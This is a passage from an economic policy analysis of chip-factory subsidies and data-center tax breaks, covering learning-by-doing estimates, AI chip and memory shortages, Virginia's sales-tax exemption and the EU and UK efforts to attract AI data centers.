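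Pledges made under this kind of pressure are weak evidence of new construction. TSMC declined to say when it would spend its latest $100 billion, and Tom's Hardware points out that a pledge that depends on demand satisfies the trade agreement without committing the company to a schedule. TSMC's 2026 capital budget is better evidence. In July, the company raised it from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion as demand for AI chips grew. That is additional investment, but demand caused it, and TSMC would have had reason to make it without government help.

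### How much moved and how much was added

Of the projects covered here, only TSMC's first fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto were producing chips in volume by autumn 2026. TSMC was expanding anyway and could have built them more cheaply in Taiwan. Most of the capacity the subsidies had produced in these cases would probably have been built elsewhere without them.

The strongest evidence that subsidies had an effect is regional. IDC estimates that, without the EU Chips Act, Europe's share of chip industry revenue would have fallen from 8.5 percent to 5.9 percent. With the Act, it expects European capacity to grow by more than 38 percent by 2030, about as fast as the rest of the world, which would keep Europe's share of capacity near 8 percent, against an EU target of 20 percent. In the United States, chipmakers began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the subsidies,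 according to a National Bureau of Economic Research paper summarized by the Congressional Research Service. Both findings suggest that subsidies brought investment to the places that paid, but a larger European share could come entirely from a smaller Asian one.

The American criteria for choosing projects don't cover what would have happened abroad. One criterion for grants to makers of materials and equipment is whether the money is "necessary to make the project viable in the U.S." GAO lists no such criterion for chip factories, though officials studied companies' expected profits when setting award amounts.

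Some of the money was a windfall. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimates that the 2025 increase in the tax credit from 25 to 35 percent will cost about $14.9 billion over ten years, and many of the projects that benefit were already under way. Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* argued that a smaller increase then under discussion probably wouldn't lead companies to plan new factories, though they would gladly take the extra money. A longer deadline would have done more to attract new factories. The increase could have led some companies to install more equipment in fabs they were already building, and the 2026 deadline gave others a reason to start sooner, but neither effect is likely to account for most of the cost.

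That leaves a large group of subsidies whose effect nobody can yet determine. It includes Intel's $7.9 billion, which no longer depends on finishing particular fabs, and the funding for Micron's delayed factories in New York. It also includes the subsidy for Samsung's Texas fab, because Samsung could have expanded in South Korea instead. Rapidus is the clearest case of added capacity, but its output is still to come. On this record, the subsidies had added little to the world's AI chip capacity by the end of 2026. They could add more by 2030 if Rapidus and Intel succeed.

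The programs also differ in how much they matter for AI. About 59 percent of the American grants went to projects for leading-edge processors and 20 percent to leading-edge memory. Europe's eleven factories will mostly make older or specialized chips, such as those that control power in electric cars. The European project most relevant to AI is Silicon Box's €3.2 billion advanced packaging plant in Italy.

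### Paying for security of supply

Defenders of these programs can accept all of this, because the aim was to move factories. The CHIPS Act directed the Commerce Department to favor projects that close gaps in domestic supply and secure chips for the military and critical infrastructure. A fab in Arizona that replaces one in Taiwan adds no chips in a normal year, but it would keep working if a blockade, a war or an earthquake stopped Taiwanese production. TSMC expects about 30 percent of its 2-nanometer and more advanced capacity to be in Arizona once its announced fabs there are complete.

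Moving chip production out of Taiwan works like insurance for AI development. Frontier labs depend on accelerators that TSMC mostly makes in Taiwan, and losing that supply could delay AI progress by far more than any subsidy could speed it up. Relocation could therefore have almost no effect on timelines in most scenarios and a large effect in a few. Its value depends on how likely the supply is to be lost, and the evaluations of the programs don't include an estimate of that probability.

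The Arizona factories also offer only partial protection against a blockade of Taiwan. An AI processor made there still needs advanced packaging, and TSMC's packaging plants in the state are not ready. The American company Amkor is building another in Arizona that should begin production in early 2028, The Tribune reported. Until then, finished wafers may have to travel to Asia for packaging, and a blockade would stop many of them. The research awards that the Commerce Department cancelled or paused included programs to help develop packaging in the United States.

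Security also justifies only some of the bidding. Moving capacity out of Taiwan reduces a shared risk, whether the factory goes to Arizona, Kumamoto or Dresden. When two allies outside Taiwan bid for the same factory, either location reduces that risk by about the same amount, so the increase in subsidy mostly benefits the chipmaker. In its evaluation, the Commission warns of subsidy races even among EU members, because national governments pay for the factories and the EU has little power to decide which ones Europe needs.

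## Whether subsidized factories raise the world supply of AI chips

A subsidy that only moves a chip factory can still change how many chips the world makes. Chipmakers improve with practice, and some of what they learn reaches other companies. A new fab in Arizona or Hokkaido could make chips cheaper everywhere, or it could make them more expensive by spreading that experience across too many sites. In either case, the fab helps AI companies only if it makes a part they are short of and opens before the shortage ends.

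### What experience is worth

Chipmakers print many chips on one disc of silicon, called a wafer, and discard the faulty ones. Early in a product's life, up to 90 percent of the output may be faulty, and experience can bring that below 10 percent, according to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994). Each working chip costs less as the yield, the share of chips that work, rises. Economists call this learning-by-doing and measure it by the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles.

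Goldberg and colleagues estimate a learning rate of about 22 percent for processors and similar chips, meaning that unit cost falls by about 22 percent each time experience doubles. Unit cost is therefore proportional to experience^−0.364, since 2^−0.364 ≈ 0.78. If subsidies raised every producer's cumulative output by 10 percent, unit cost would fall by about 3.4 percent (1.1^−0.364 ≈ 0.966).

Customers might see little of the 3.4 percent saving in production costs. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), so production costs were about a third of what customers paid. Wafer prices would fall by about 1.1 percent if TSMC passed on the whole saving, and it has little reason to do that while it has more orders than it can fill. Yield matters more in a shortage, because if the whole saving came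 from higher yield, the same wafers would supply 3.5 percent more working chips.

Ten percent is also a large increase in cumulative output, which counts every chip ever made with a technology. A fab that adds 10 percent to yearly output adds less than that to the cumulative total for many years.

### Learning rates inferred from prices

Governments report chip subsidies inconsistently and chipmakers keep their costs secret, so Goldberg and colleagues estimated both from prices. The prices come from a survey by the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry group, of companies that design chips and pay others to make them. Its 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019 cover about a fifth of the wafers that such companies bought. Each response gives the price, the quantity, some technical details and the country of the factory, but not its owner, so the model treats each country as a single chipmaker.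 The data exclude memory chips.

Goldberg and colleagues first estimated how buyers respond to price. When one country's price rose by 1 percent relative to others making the same type of chip, its orders fell by about 16 percent. Competition that strong limits the markup over cost to between about 6 and 17 percent, and subtracting the markup from the price gives an estimate of cost. But a chipmaker that expects its costs to fall with experience will charge less early on to win orders. They corrected for this, and estimated that Taiwanese prices would typically have been 9 percent higher without that motive. They then explained each country's costs by its wages, the complexity of its chips, the technology, the date and accumulated experience, and treated the unexplained part as a subsidy.

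By this measure, every other country or region subsidized production more than Taiwan did. The unexplained saving was 6.8 percent in Japan, 6.6 percent in South Korea, 6.3 percent in China, 4.9 percent in Europe and 4.3 percent in the United States. China's support was also unexceptional in a separate count of policies that governments announced between 2010 and 2022, in which South Korea had committed $51 for every $1,000 of its average annual GDP and China $42.

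An unexplained saving is weak evidence of a subsidy, because better management or cheaper land would have the same effect. The method also measures help with running costs, while recent programs mostly pay for construction. TSMC's 2026 prices are about three times its production costs, a much higher markup than those in the model, which describes a more competitive market than the one AI companies now buy in.

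The estimated learning rate depends heavily on how much chipmakers are assumed to learn from one another. When Goldberg and colleagues assumed that a country learned only from its own output of each technology, they estimated a rate of 4.5 percent. Adding what it learned from its other technologies raised the estimate to 12.4 percent, and adding foreign output raised it to 22.3 percent. The increase comes from latecomers' prices. For example, Chinese suppliers of 90-nanometer chips entered well below the Taiwanese and Japanese price, then cut prices slowly. This pattern suggests slow learning if they started from nothing, but fast learning if they started with knowledge from abroad. Early Chinese government subsidies could have produced the same pattern. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they found that latecomers in other countries also entered at low prices.

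In the preferred estimate, a producer learns about 14 percent as much from a chip made in another country as from one of its own, with a wide margin of error of about 2 to 25 percent. But the rest of the world often makes more than seven times as many chips of a given type as any one country, so a producer can learn more in total from foreign production than from its own.

Irwin and Klenow had found something similar in DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, using quarterly shipments from 32 companies over seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992. The learning rate averaged 20 percent, and a company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a competitor making one. Companies learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. Irwin and Klenow concluded that a country that subsidizes its own chipmakers partly provides "an international public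 good".

The two studies disagree about whether experience with one type of chip helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a marginally significant effect in only two of seven generations. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that making a chip of a different type adds 18 percent as much experience as making one of the same type. By either estimate, subsidized factories that make older chips, such as TSMC's in Dresden, do little to lower the cost of AI processors. The 22 percent may be too high, since *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of DRAM, found less learning once it accounted for companies that make several products.

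### The cost of splitting production

Allied subsidies spread chipmaking over more countries, which can slow learning. Suppose the world makes a fixed number of chips, either all in one country or half in each of two, with a separate company running each site. The table uses the 22 percent learning rate.

| How much a chip made at the other site teaches, compared with one's own | Extra unit cost from splitting production in half |
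|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% |
| 14% as much (Goldberg and colleagues) | 23% |
| 32% as much (Irwin and Klenow) | 16% |
| Just as much | 0% |

These costs are much larger than the 3.4 percent gain from 10 percent more output, so a subsidy that splits production between rivals and adds only a little to the total can make chips more expensive.

TSMC's Arizona fabs avoid most of this cost, as the first one's Taiwan-level yields suggest, because TSMC can pass on what it learns at its fabs in Taiwan. Irwin and Klenow cite IBM engineers who described a similar exchange in 1982, when IBM's plants in Vermont and Germany compared their yields on a memory chip and both improved. But sharing takes effort, and a company loses some knowledge when it moves a process. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* traces learning to deliberate engineering work, and some of the resulting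 knowledge applies only to the plant where engineers developed the process.

Rapidus, the new Japanese chipmaker, is more exposed because it has no output of its own to learn from. It also does little to lower its competitors' costs. By the Goldberg estimate, TSMC's costs would fall by about 0.5 percent if a foreign rival made extra chips equal to a tenth of everything TSMC had produced with a given technology.

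A subsidy race could still raise world output. A producer learns the most from the first chips it makes, so spreading early experience over several countries might do little harm and bring in competitors that push prices down. Goldberg and colleagues describe this possibility and are testing it by simulating a race between two countries.

### What AI companies lacked in 2026

TSMC's most advanced factories could not meet demand in 2026. In October the company said that orders exceeded supply even after it had checked whether customers could pay and would have enough electricity, and that 2027 would be tighter (박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). TSMC has an interest in sounding confident, but it had sent a team to the United States to check on power supply and data center construction. Its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each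 year.

AI chip output can grow much faster than that by taking over capacity from other products. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer equipment to make newer 3-nanometer chips. In the second quarter, its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose 20 percent from the previous quarter, while smartphone revenue fell 4 percent. Subsidized factories can therefore increase AI chip supply indirectly by taking over work from lines that could make AI chips. But a factory using older technology, such as one that makes camera chips, frees no capacity for accelerators unless its customers would otherwise have used advanced lines.

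TSMC's chief executive said in July that advanced packaging was also in short supply, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC planned to spend 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and smaller items.

Memory was probably the worst shortage. SK Hynix, which supplies Nvidia with high-bandwidth memory, said in October that the shortage could last through 2030 and that long-term agreements already covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its chief executive expected 2027 to be the worst year (Roach 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). By early August, memory makers had allocated much of their 2027 output (Han 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly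 lock in supply*). Sellers gain when buyers expect a long shortage, however, and outside analysts are less pessimistic. Hwang (2026, *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*) expected 2028 to be the turning point, as new plants start up.

Memory makers have shifted production from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory because AI companies pay more. Accelerator makers can therefore keep getting memory while phone and computer makers face shortages, so a subsidized plant that makes ordinary DRAM may help phone and computer makers more than it helps AI.

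The American grants mostly supported the advanced processors and memory that were in short supply. After cancelling or pausing its packaging awards, the Commerce Department proposed $874 million for a new group of companies in the summer of 2026, according to Christopher Cytera of the Center for European Policy Analysis. GlobalFoundries could receive up to $300 million for photonics, which uses light to move data between chips. Kepler could receive up to $245 million for a new kind of AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for equipment that stacks and connects chips.

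These companies are working on the right problems, but the awards are only letters of intent, and they total no more than TSMC spends on packaging and related items in two months. South Korea supports memory directly through its 20 percent tax credit for large chipmakers. If all of SK Hynix's planned 2026 spending on capacity qualified, the credit would be worth about 8 trillion won, equal to nine days of the company's operating profit in the third quarter.

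### From decision to chips

TSMC says it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. It now expects its second Arizona fab to reach volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张, about five years after the CHIPS Act.

| Program | Started | First or next output relevant to AI | Earliest year it affects AI |
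|---|---|---|---|
| United States: processors | 2022 | TSMC's first Arizona fab in late 2024, second in 2027 | 2025, more from 2028 |
| United States: memory | 2022 | SK Hynix no earlier than late 2027, Micron's New York fab in late 2030 | 2028 |
| United States: packaging | 2022 | Amkor's Arizona plant in early 2028 | 2028 |
| United States: 2026 letters of intent | 2026 | No production date | Probably 2030 or later |
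| Japan: Rapidus | 2022 | 2027, if it keeps to its plan | 2028 |
| South Korea: higher tax credit | 2025 | New memory plants around 2028 | 2028 |
| Europe: EU Chips Act | 2023 | TSMC's Dresden fab in late 2027, for cars and industry | Little effect |

The dates in the last column include several months for packaging the chips and installing them in a data center. The date for SK Hynix comes from CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, which forecasts that the company's new plants in the United States and South Korea will not ease the shortage before then. Some of the output in the table would have existed without subsidies, so the dates are the earliest that subsidies could affect supply.

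How soon a new fab produces chips depends partly on where it is built. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and planned to start volume production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. The second Arizona fab will have taken nearly five years from its announcement. The difference is partly because TSMC already had 3-nanometer fabs and suppliers in Tainan, and partly because it held back in Arizona while it waited for the grant. Still, a subsidy that draws a fab away from a site like Tainan can delay the chips by years.

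### Fear of a glut

Chipmakers have reasons to build less than their customers want. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* reports that a memory fab takes at least two years to build and equip, and that the industry worries overinvestment could cause another collapse once demand cools. During the last collapse, in early 2023, the industry held 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. IDC (2026) says producers are deliberately limiting supply and putting profit ahead of volume.

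SK Hynix fits this description. It planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025 but less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone. It also planned to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that came from a one-off gain on another investment. In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 percent but left its capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). That is weaker evidence of caution, because TSMC also said that chipmaking equipment was hard to get and that it would spend considerably more over the next few years.

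Cytera argues that public money reduces the risk of moving first, and that private investors then carry most of the burden. Whether that would make a large chipmaker expand depends on how likely it thinks demand is to collapse. Suppose a memory fab costs $20 billion. After running costs, it earns $50 billion over its life if AI demand holds and $5 billion if demand collapses. Building it is worthwhile only if the company puts the chance of collapse below 67 percent. A 35 percent tax credit cuts the cost to $13 billion and raises that threshold to 82 percent, so it changes the decision only for a company whose estimate falls between the two. A company that expects a shortage until 2030 probably puts the chance below 67 percent.

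The credit matters more if profits shrink. If the fab would earn only $30 billion with strong demand, the credit changes the decision for any company that puts the chance of a slump between 40 and 68 percent. A fab started in 2027 may not open until 2029 or later, when memory prices could be much lower, so today's profits may overstate what it will earn. SK Hynix's shares had already lost about half their value since the middle of the year, partly because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending.

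A company also receives a grant in a boom, when it needs no help. A government could instead promise to buy chips at a minimum price if the market collapsed, which would address the fear of a collapse and cost little if demand held. Customers already offer part of this protection through long-term agreements, but the ones SK Hynix has disclosed cover 2027 and 2028, a small part of a new fab's working life.

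Cytera's argument is stronger for smaller companies such as Kepler and Multibeam, which have no record profits to invest and may build nothing without a grant. Equipment, construction time and doubts about demand after 2028 probably limit expansion at SK Hynix and TSMC more than the cost of a fab does.

If subsidies did lead memory makers to expand less cautiously, a glut could follow, a risk that Howell (2026) raises in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. Chipmakers and taxpayers would lose money, while AI companies would get cheaper memory. Some of that gain would be temporary, because chipmakers that lose money in a glut build fewer fabs afterward.

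## Data-center tax breaks: the evidence from American states

Data centers are easier to study than chip factories because companies build hundreds of them and most American states offer nearly the same tax break to attract them. By 2024, 34 states exempted data centers from sales tax on their equipment and another four had no sales tax, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates state programs for Virginia's legislature. States also share a currency and federal laws and have no tariffs between them, so fewer other differences obscure the effect of taxes. Some states also keep good records. Virginia, for example, has required every company that uses its exemption to report its purchases, jobs and tax savings each year since 2022.

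American states are a good test of how readily data centers move when taxes differ, but a poor guide to what a country gains by attracting them. Unlike countries, states can't offer visas or set tariffs, and they gain nothing in national security by winning a data center from a neighbor. They also share power grids. PJM, which coordinates the grid in Virginia, covers several other eastern and midwestern states, so a company that moves a project between these states may still be waiting for the same power plants.

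### What the exemption is worth

To qualify for Virginia's sales tax exemption, a company must promise to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay one and a half times the local average wage. Poorer areas have lower thresholds. In return, the company doesn't pay the tax, about 6 percent, on servers, network hardware, cooling equipment and backup generators. The exemption runs until 2035 and also covers replacement equipment.

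Much of the exemption's value comes from replacing servers, which companies typically do about every five years. Suppose a company fills a building with $1 billion of servers and replaces them every five years at the same price. At a 6 percent tax rate, the exemption saves it $60 million on the first set and $240 million on four sets over 20 years. If the company discounts later savings at 10 percent a year, the exemption is worth about $135 million when it chooses the site, and $75 million of that comes from replacements.

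Virginia's exemption has become more expensive as companies spend more on servers. Companies saved about $929 million in fiscal 2023, according to JLARC. In fiscal 2025 they bought $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and saved $1.94 billion, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The companies report these figures, and the state doesn't check them. A few companies receive most of the savings. About 30 used the exemption in fiscal 2023, and the median company saved $5.4 million.

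Any company that meets the conditions gets the data-center tax exemption, so the cost can rise far above the forecast without a new vote. Georgia's two programs cost more than $1 billion in fiscal 2025, and the governor's budget office expected the cost to nearly triple by 2027, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Texas raised its cost projection from $130 million to $1 billion in 2025.

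### How Virginia reached 90 percent

Supporters of the exemption often cite an estimate from JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) that 90 percent of the subsidized investment would not have come to Virginia without it. University of Virginia economists working for JLARC first estimated that data centers had saved about $400 million in state sales tax between fiscal 2010 and 2017. They then calculated that the savings equaled 21 percent of the same data centers' operating costs over 20 years. Finally, they used a scale by Timothy Bartik, an economist who studies business incentives, that converts the size of an incentive into the share of investment that would not have happened without it. For an incentive that large, the scale gave "up to 90 percent".

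JLARC warned that this method considers only costs and ignores the other factors in a company's choice of site. The method also counts only operating costs, which leaves out most of what a data center costs. If $400 million is 21 percent of operating costs, those costs were about $1.9 billion, but the same data centers had already invested roughly $11.6 billion in buildings and equipment. The exemption cost the state $33 per $1,000 invested, not much more than the $24 for its average incentive. A scale that predicts a very strong effect from the exemption's share of operating costs would probably predict a much weaker one from its share of investment.

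JLARC also interviewed seven data center companies in December 2018 and January 2019. All seven used the exemption, and an industry group, the Northern Virginia Technology Council, had supplied their names. They ranked incentives among their top four reasons for choosing a site and said the exemption had decided their choice between sites with similar costs. That is believable, but companies have a reason to tell a state that its tax break matters. JLARC also recommended studying whether Virginia could reduce the exemption without slowing the industry's growth. Virginia would have little room to do so if 90 percent of the investment depended on the exemption.

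There is some historical evidence that Virginia's exemption attracted investment. The state adopted a broad exemption in 2010, after Google and Apple had chosen North Carolina for large data centers, and investment in Virginia then grew. But cloud computing was growing at the same time, and JLARC cautioned that the timing alone doesn't prove the exemption caused the growth. According to Cardinal News, Virginia had also passed a narrower exemption in 2008 to win the Apple project, but Apple still chose North Carolina.

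In 2024 JLARC did not estimate the share of investment that would not have come without the exemption, and said the exemption's exact importance was impossible to determine. It interviewed 12 companies and developers, who all said that letting the exemption expire would make it harder for Virginia to attract data centers. It also compared the main American markets. Only California and northern New Jersey charged sales tax and offered no exemption, and both markets were small given how close they are to Silicon Valley and New York's banks. The comparison is better evidence than the interviews, although land and electricity are also expensive in both places.

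County property taxes in Virginia suggest a weaker effect. JLARC calculated that counties would collect between $0.4 million and $10.8 million over five years on $150 million of equipment. The difference is about 7 percent of the equipment's cost, more than the sales-tax exemption saves on the same purchase. If a saving of that size decided nine projects in ten, most of the industry should be in the counties with the lowest taxes, yet about half of it is in Loudoun County, which gets 31 percent of its local tax revenue from data centers. But many of Loudoun's data centers need to be near their customers and one another. Data centers that train AI models can be farther away, so they may respond more to taxes than the ones JLARC studied in 2019.

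### What other estimates say

Georgia has a similar exemption but a much lower estimated but-for share, 30 percent. The University of Georgia evaluated the exemption for the state's auditors in December 2025 and concluded that companies would have built 70 percent of the data centers without it, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*.

A correction a few weeks later showed how much the but-for share matters. The auditors first credited data centers with 28,350 construction jobs and $3.4 billion of economic output in 2025. In January they cut the figures to 8,505 jobs and $1 billion, according to GPB's *Error in state auditors data center review inflated job production* (2026). The new job figure is exactly 30 percent of the old one, apparently because the first version counted the jobs at every data center, including those that companies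 would have built anyway.

| Estimate | What it covers | But-for share |
|---|---|---|
| JLARC | Virginia's data center exemption, 2010–2017 | Up to 90% |
| Slattery | Large deals between states and companies, 2002–2017 | About 50% |
| University of Georgia | Georgia's data center exemption | 30% |
| Bartik | Typical business incentives, from a 2018 review of research | 2–25% |

Bartik's range for typical incentives is far below the 90 percent that JLARC got from Bartik's scale. The two are consistent only if the data center exemption is exceptionally generous, and that depends on whether one compares it with operating costs or with total investment. Slattery's estimate is higher than Bartik's range, probably because it covers large projects for which governments competed directly. Slattery and Owen Zidar (2020) reviewed state and local incentives and found some evidence that winning a company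 adds jobs directly, but no strong evidence that tax incentives for individual companies increase growth in the wider economy.

To judge whether the exemption pays for itself, Virginia still assumes that 90 percent of the investment would not have come without it. The Virginia Department of Taxation expects the investments of fiscal 2024 and 2025 to bring in $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years, against $3.2 billion in lost sales tax, for a net gain of $2.1 billion. It estimates that without the exemption, the state and its localities would have collected about $0.9 billion from the tenth of the investment that would still have come.

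The result depends almost entirely on that tenth. By the same arithmetic, Virginia breaks even at a but-for share of about 75 percent. At Georgia's 30 percent, the state and its localities would have collected $6.0 billion without the exemption, nearly three times as much as with it. The department doesn't test a lower figure, though it mentions that a later JLARC analysis used 100 percent.

### Why the shares say nothing about the national total

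These estimates, like any but-for share, concern only one place. The companies JLARC interviewed in 2024 said that, without the exemption, new development would probably shift from Virginia to other markets. If they are right, most of the investment that the exemption brings to Virginia would otherwise have gone to those markets, and the exemption barely changes the number of data centers in the country.

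The exemptions could still add some computing nationally because so many states offer them. In 2008 Virginia became the seventh state to adopt one, and the total reached 28 by 2019 and 34 by 2024. Competition between states has spread a discount of around 6 percent on servers across most of the country. If the discount applied worldwide, the elasticities used earlier for a general subsidy would imply about 1 percent more compute when chips and power are scarce, and about 5 percent more when supply is flexible. The actual effect must be smaller, because the discount covers only American sites and doesn't apply to everything a data center buys.

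### The reversals of 2026

Several states turned against their exemptions because of the rising cost. In February 2026 Virginia's Senate proposed ending the state's exemption, while the House of Delegates wanted to extend it and add conditions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026). The Senate's plan would have ended it on January 1, 2027, eight years early. The regular session closed without a budget because the two chambers couldn't agree.

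The final budget keeps the exemption. It adds a tax on the electricity data centers use, which should raise at most $600 million a year, but omits the environmental standards the House wanted, News From The States reported. Companies that generate their own power must report their consumption and pay the tax directly, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Legislators also ordered a new study of the exemption.

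The new tax recovers less than a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025. Data centers in Virginia used about 5,050 megawatts in 2024, so a 100-megawatt site would pay about $12 million a year if the tax raised the full $600 million from that capacity. The site's bill would fall as the industry grew. By the Carnegie estimate, a site of that size can earn nearly $200 million a month, so the tax is unlikely to drive many AI companies out of the state. The tax also falls on electricity while the exemption covers equipment, so companies with the most expensive chips per megawatt keep the most tax savings.

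Washington State, by contrast, has charged companies sales tax since July 1, 2026 when they replace or refurbish old servers (Plautz, 2026, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*). A company with a finished building and a power connection is less likely to leave than one still choosing a site, so the state may collect this tax without losing many existing data centers. The tax could still deter new ones, because in the earlier example replacements accounted for more than half of the exemption's value at the time the company chose the site.

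The Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026) suggests that the state had little to lose near Seattle. Companies using the exemption in three urban counties saved $42.4 million between 2023 and 2026 and reported 53 new permanent jobs that paid a family wage, or $800,000 in savings per job. However, the work also supported nearly 300 temporary construction jobs, and the data centers paid more property tax afterward. An earlier state workgroup listed tax incentives among the main reasons for choosing a site in Washington, but industry representatives told the group that nothing else mattered without electricity, according to the Washington State Department of Revenue (2025).

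Ohio's governor imposed a moratorium on the state's tax exemption for data centers, according to *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak, 2026), a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes.

These changes are too recent to show whether projects will move, shrink or stay. Virginia kept its exemption, so it can't show what happens when one ends. Washington's change applies to replacements, so its effect will depend on what companies do when their current servers wear out. Companies choose a site well before construction starts, and a single building takes 12 to 18 months to build, so most data centers that opened in 2026 reflect the old rules. The effect should appear first in announcements of new projects, but even those will be hard to interpret if a company cites taxes for a move it made to get power sooner.

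The threat of repeal can itself affect where companies build. Companies usually compare the costs of sites over 15 to 20 years, and some told JLARC in 2024 that the exemption's 2035 expiry date could influence their decisions within a few years. After Virginia's Senate tried to end the exemption in 2026, companies may count on fewer years of savings, which would make the state's future bids worth less to them even though the law has barely changed.

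### Whether the exemption is a subsidy at all

Walczak argues that the exemption is ordinary tax policy, because a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy and not on the equipment businesses use to make it. If a state taxes a server and then taxes a product made with its help, customers pay tax on tax, which economists call pyramiding. A grocery chain, for example, uses data centers to manage its stock, prices and payroll, so a tax on servers raises the cost of food, which most states exempt from sales tax.

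States already accept this principle for factories. Walczak counts 46 states that either exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no sales tax. Only two states exempt all data centers automatically, while most others require promises of investment or jobs. Walczak attributes the difference to legislators having written the factory exemptions before data centers were important. When they later exempted servers too, they presented it as an incentive so that they could take credit for particular projects. JLARC, which has no stake in the industry, also noted in 2024 that the exemption fits the usual treatment of business equipment.

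Critics reply that states often don't tax what data centers sell either, so some of the value never enters the tax base. Walczak answers that businesses buy most of these services and use them to make things that states do tax. Free, ad-supported services are an exception, but by Walczak's rough estimate they make up only about 15 percent of the total.

Walczak's argument is strong as tax design, and if states should never tax servers, Virginia's $1.94 billion is not money it gave away. But the exemption may still affect where companies build. A company saves the same 6 percent whether legislators call it a subsidy or a correction, and it will prefer a state that doesn't tax servers to one that does. Virginia's agreements with companies also show that the state uses the exemption to compete, since it asks for investment and jobs in return.

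The distinction matters more when comparing countries. Most other rich countries have a value-added tax, which businesses pay on their equipment and then reclaim, so a company that builds in Finland or Japan normally bears no sales or value-added tax on its servers. American sales-tax exemptions therefore don't make servers cheaper in the United States than in these countries. If every state repealed its exemption, equipping a data center would cost several percent more in most of the United States than abroad.

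## Countries bidding for data centers: tax, power and speed

Most rich countries already let companies reclaim the tax on their servers, so their governments compete for data centers in other ways. Some offer cheap electricity, prepared land or a quick grid connection. Others offer years without profit tax or promise to buy computing time.

### What governments offer

The European Union is trying to attract AI data centers by committing in advance to buy computing time on them. In July 2026 EuroHPC JU, its joint supercomputing body, invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, four with at least 75,000 AI accelerators each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The builders raise the construction money. Once a site opens, the EU will buy time worth at most 17 percent of what the site's computing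 equipment costs, and the participating countries must at least match that, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026).

In the first phase, the EU will spend at most €100 million on purchases from each of up to four sites, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. If national governments match that, public purchases would equal 4 to 5 percent of the €4 billion to €5 billion that a gigafactory costs. Foreign cloud companies may also sign up as major customers, so some of the capacity could replace data centers they would have rented or built elsewhere.

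The program is running late. In October the Commission moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders often wait until the last days. In November the deadline for one group of sites moved again, to February 4, 2027, because member states needed time to finish their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The Commission had been aiming to open the sites in mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Together the seven sites would hold at least 600,000 accelerators. If each accelerator drew as much power as those at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the seven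 sites would need about 1.2 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 1 gigawatt that the world's largest single cluster had already reached by March 2026.

Britain has announced AI Growth Zones, where it promises discounted electricity, faster planning decisions and a grid connection up to five years sooner. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports that Ofgem, the energy regulator, counted about 73 gigawatts of data centers waiting for a connection, against about 2 gigawatts connected. In September the government created Great British Grid, a publicly owned body meant to speed up work on the network (Mishra, 2026, *UK launches Great British Grid to speed-up connections*).

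France has prepared sites in advance. Officials have completed land permitting at 12 locations and identified four more, near power stations, that could connect to the grid almost immediately. This directly addresses delays, though each site still needs a company willing to build on it.

India is offering foreign data center operators a 20-year tax holiday on profits from customers worldwide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an eligible 100-megawatt data center could save more than $500 million. The holiday had not taken effect by June 2026, and American companies would still owe some tax at home.

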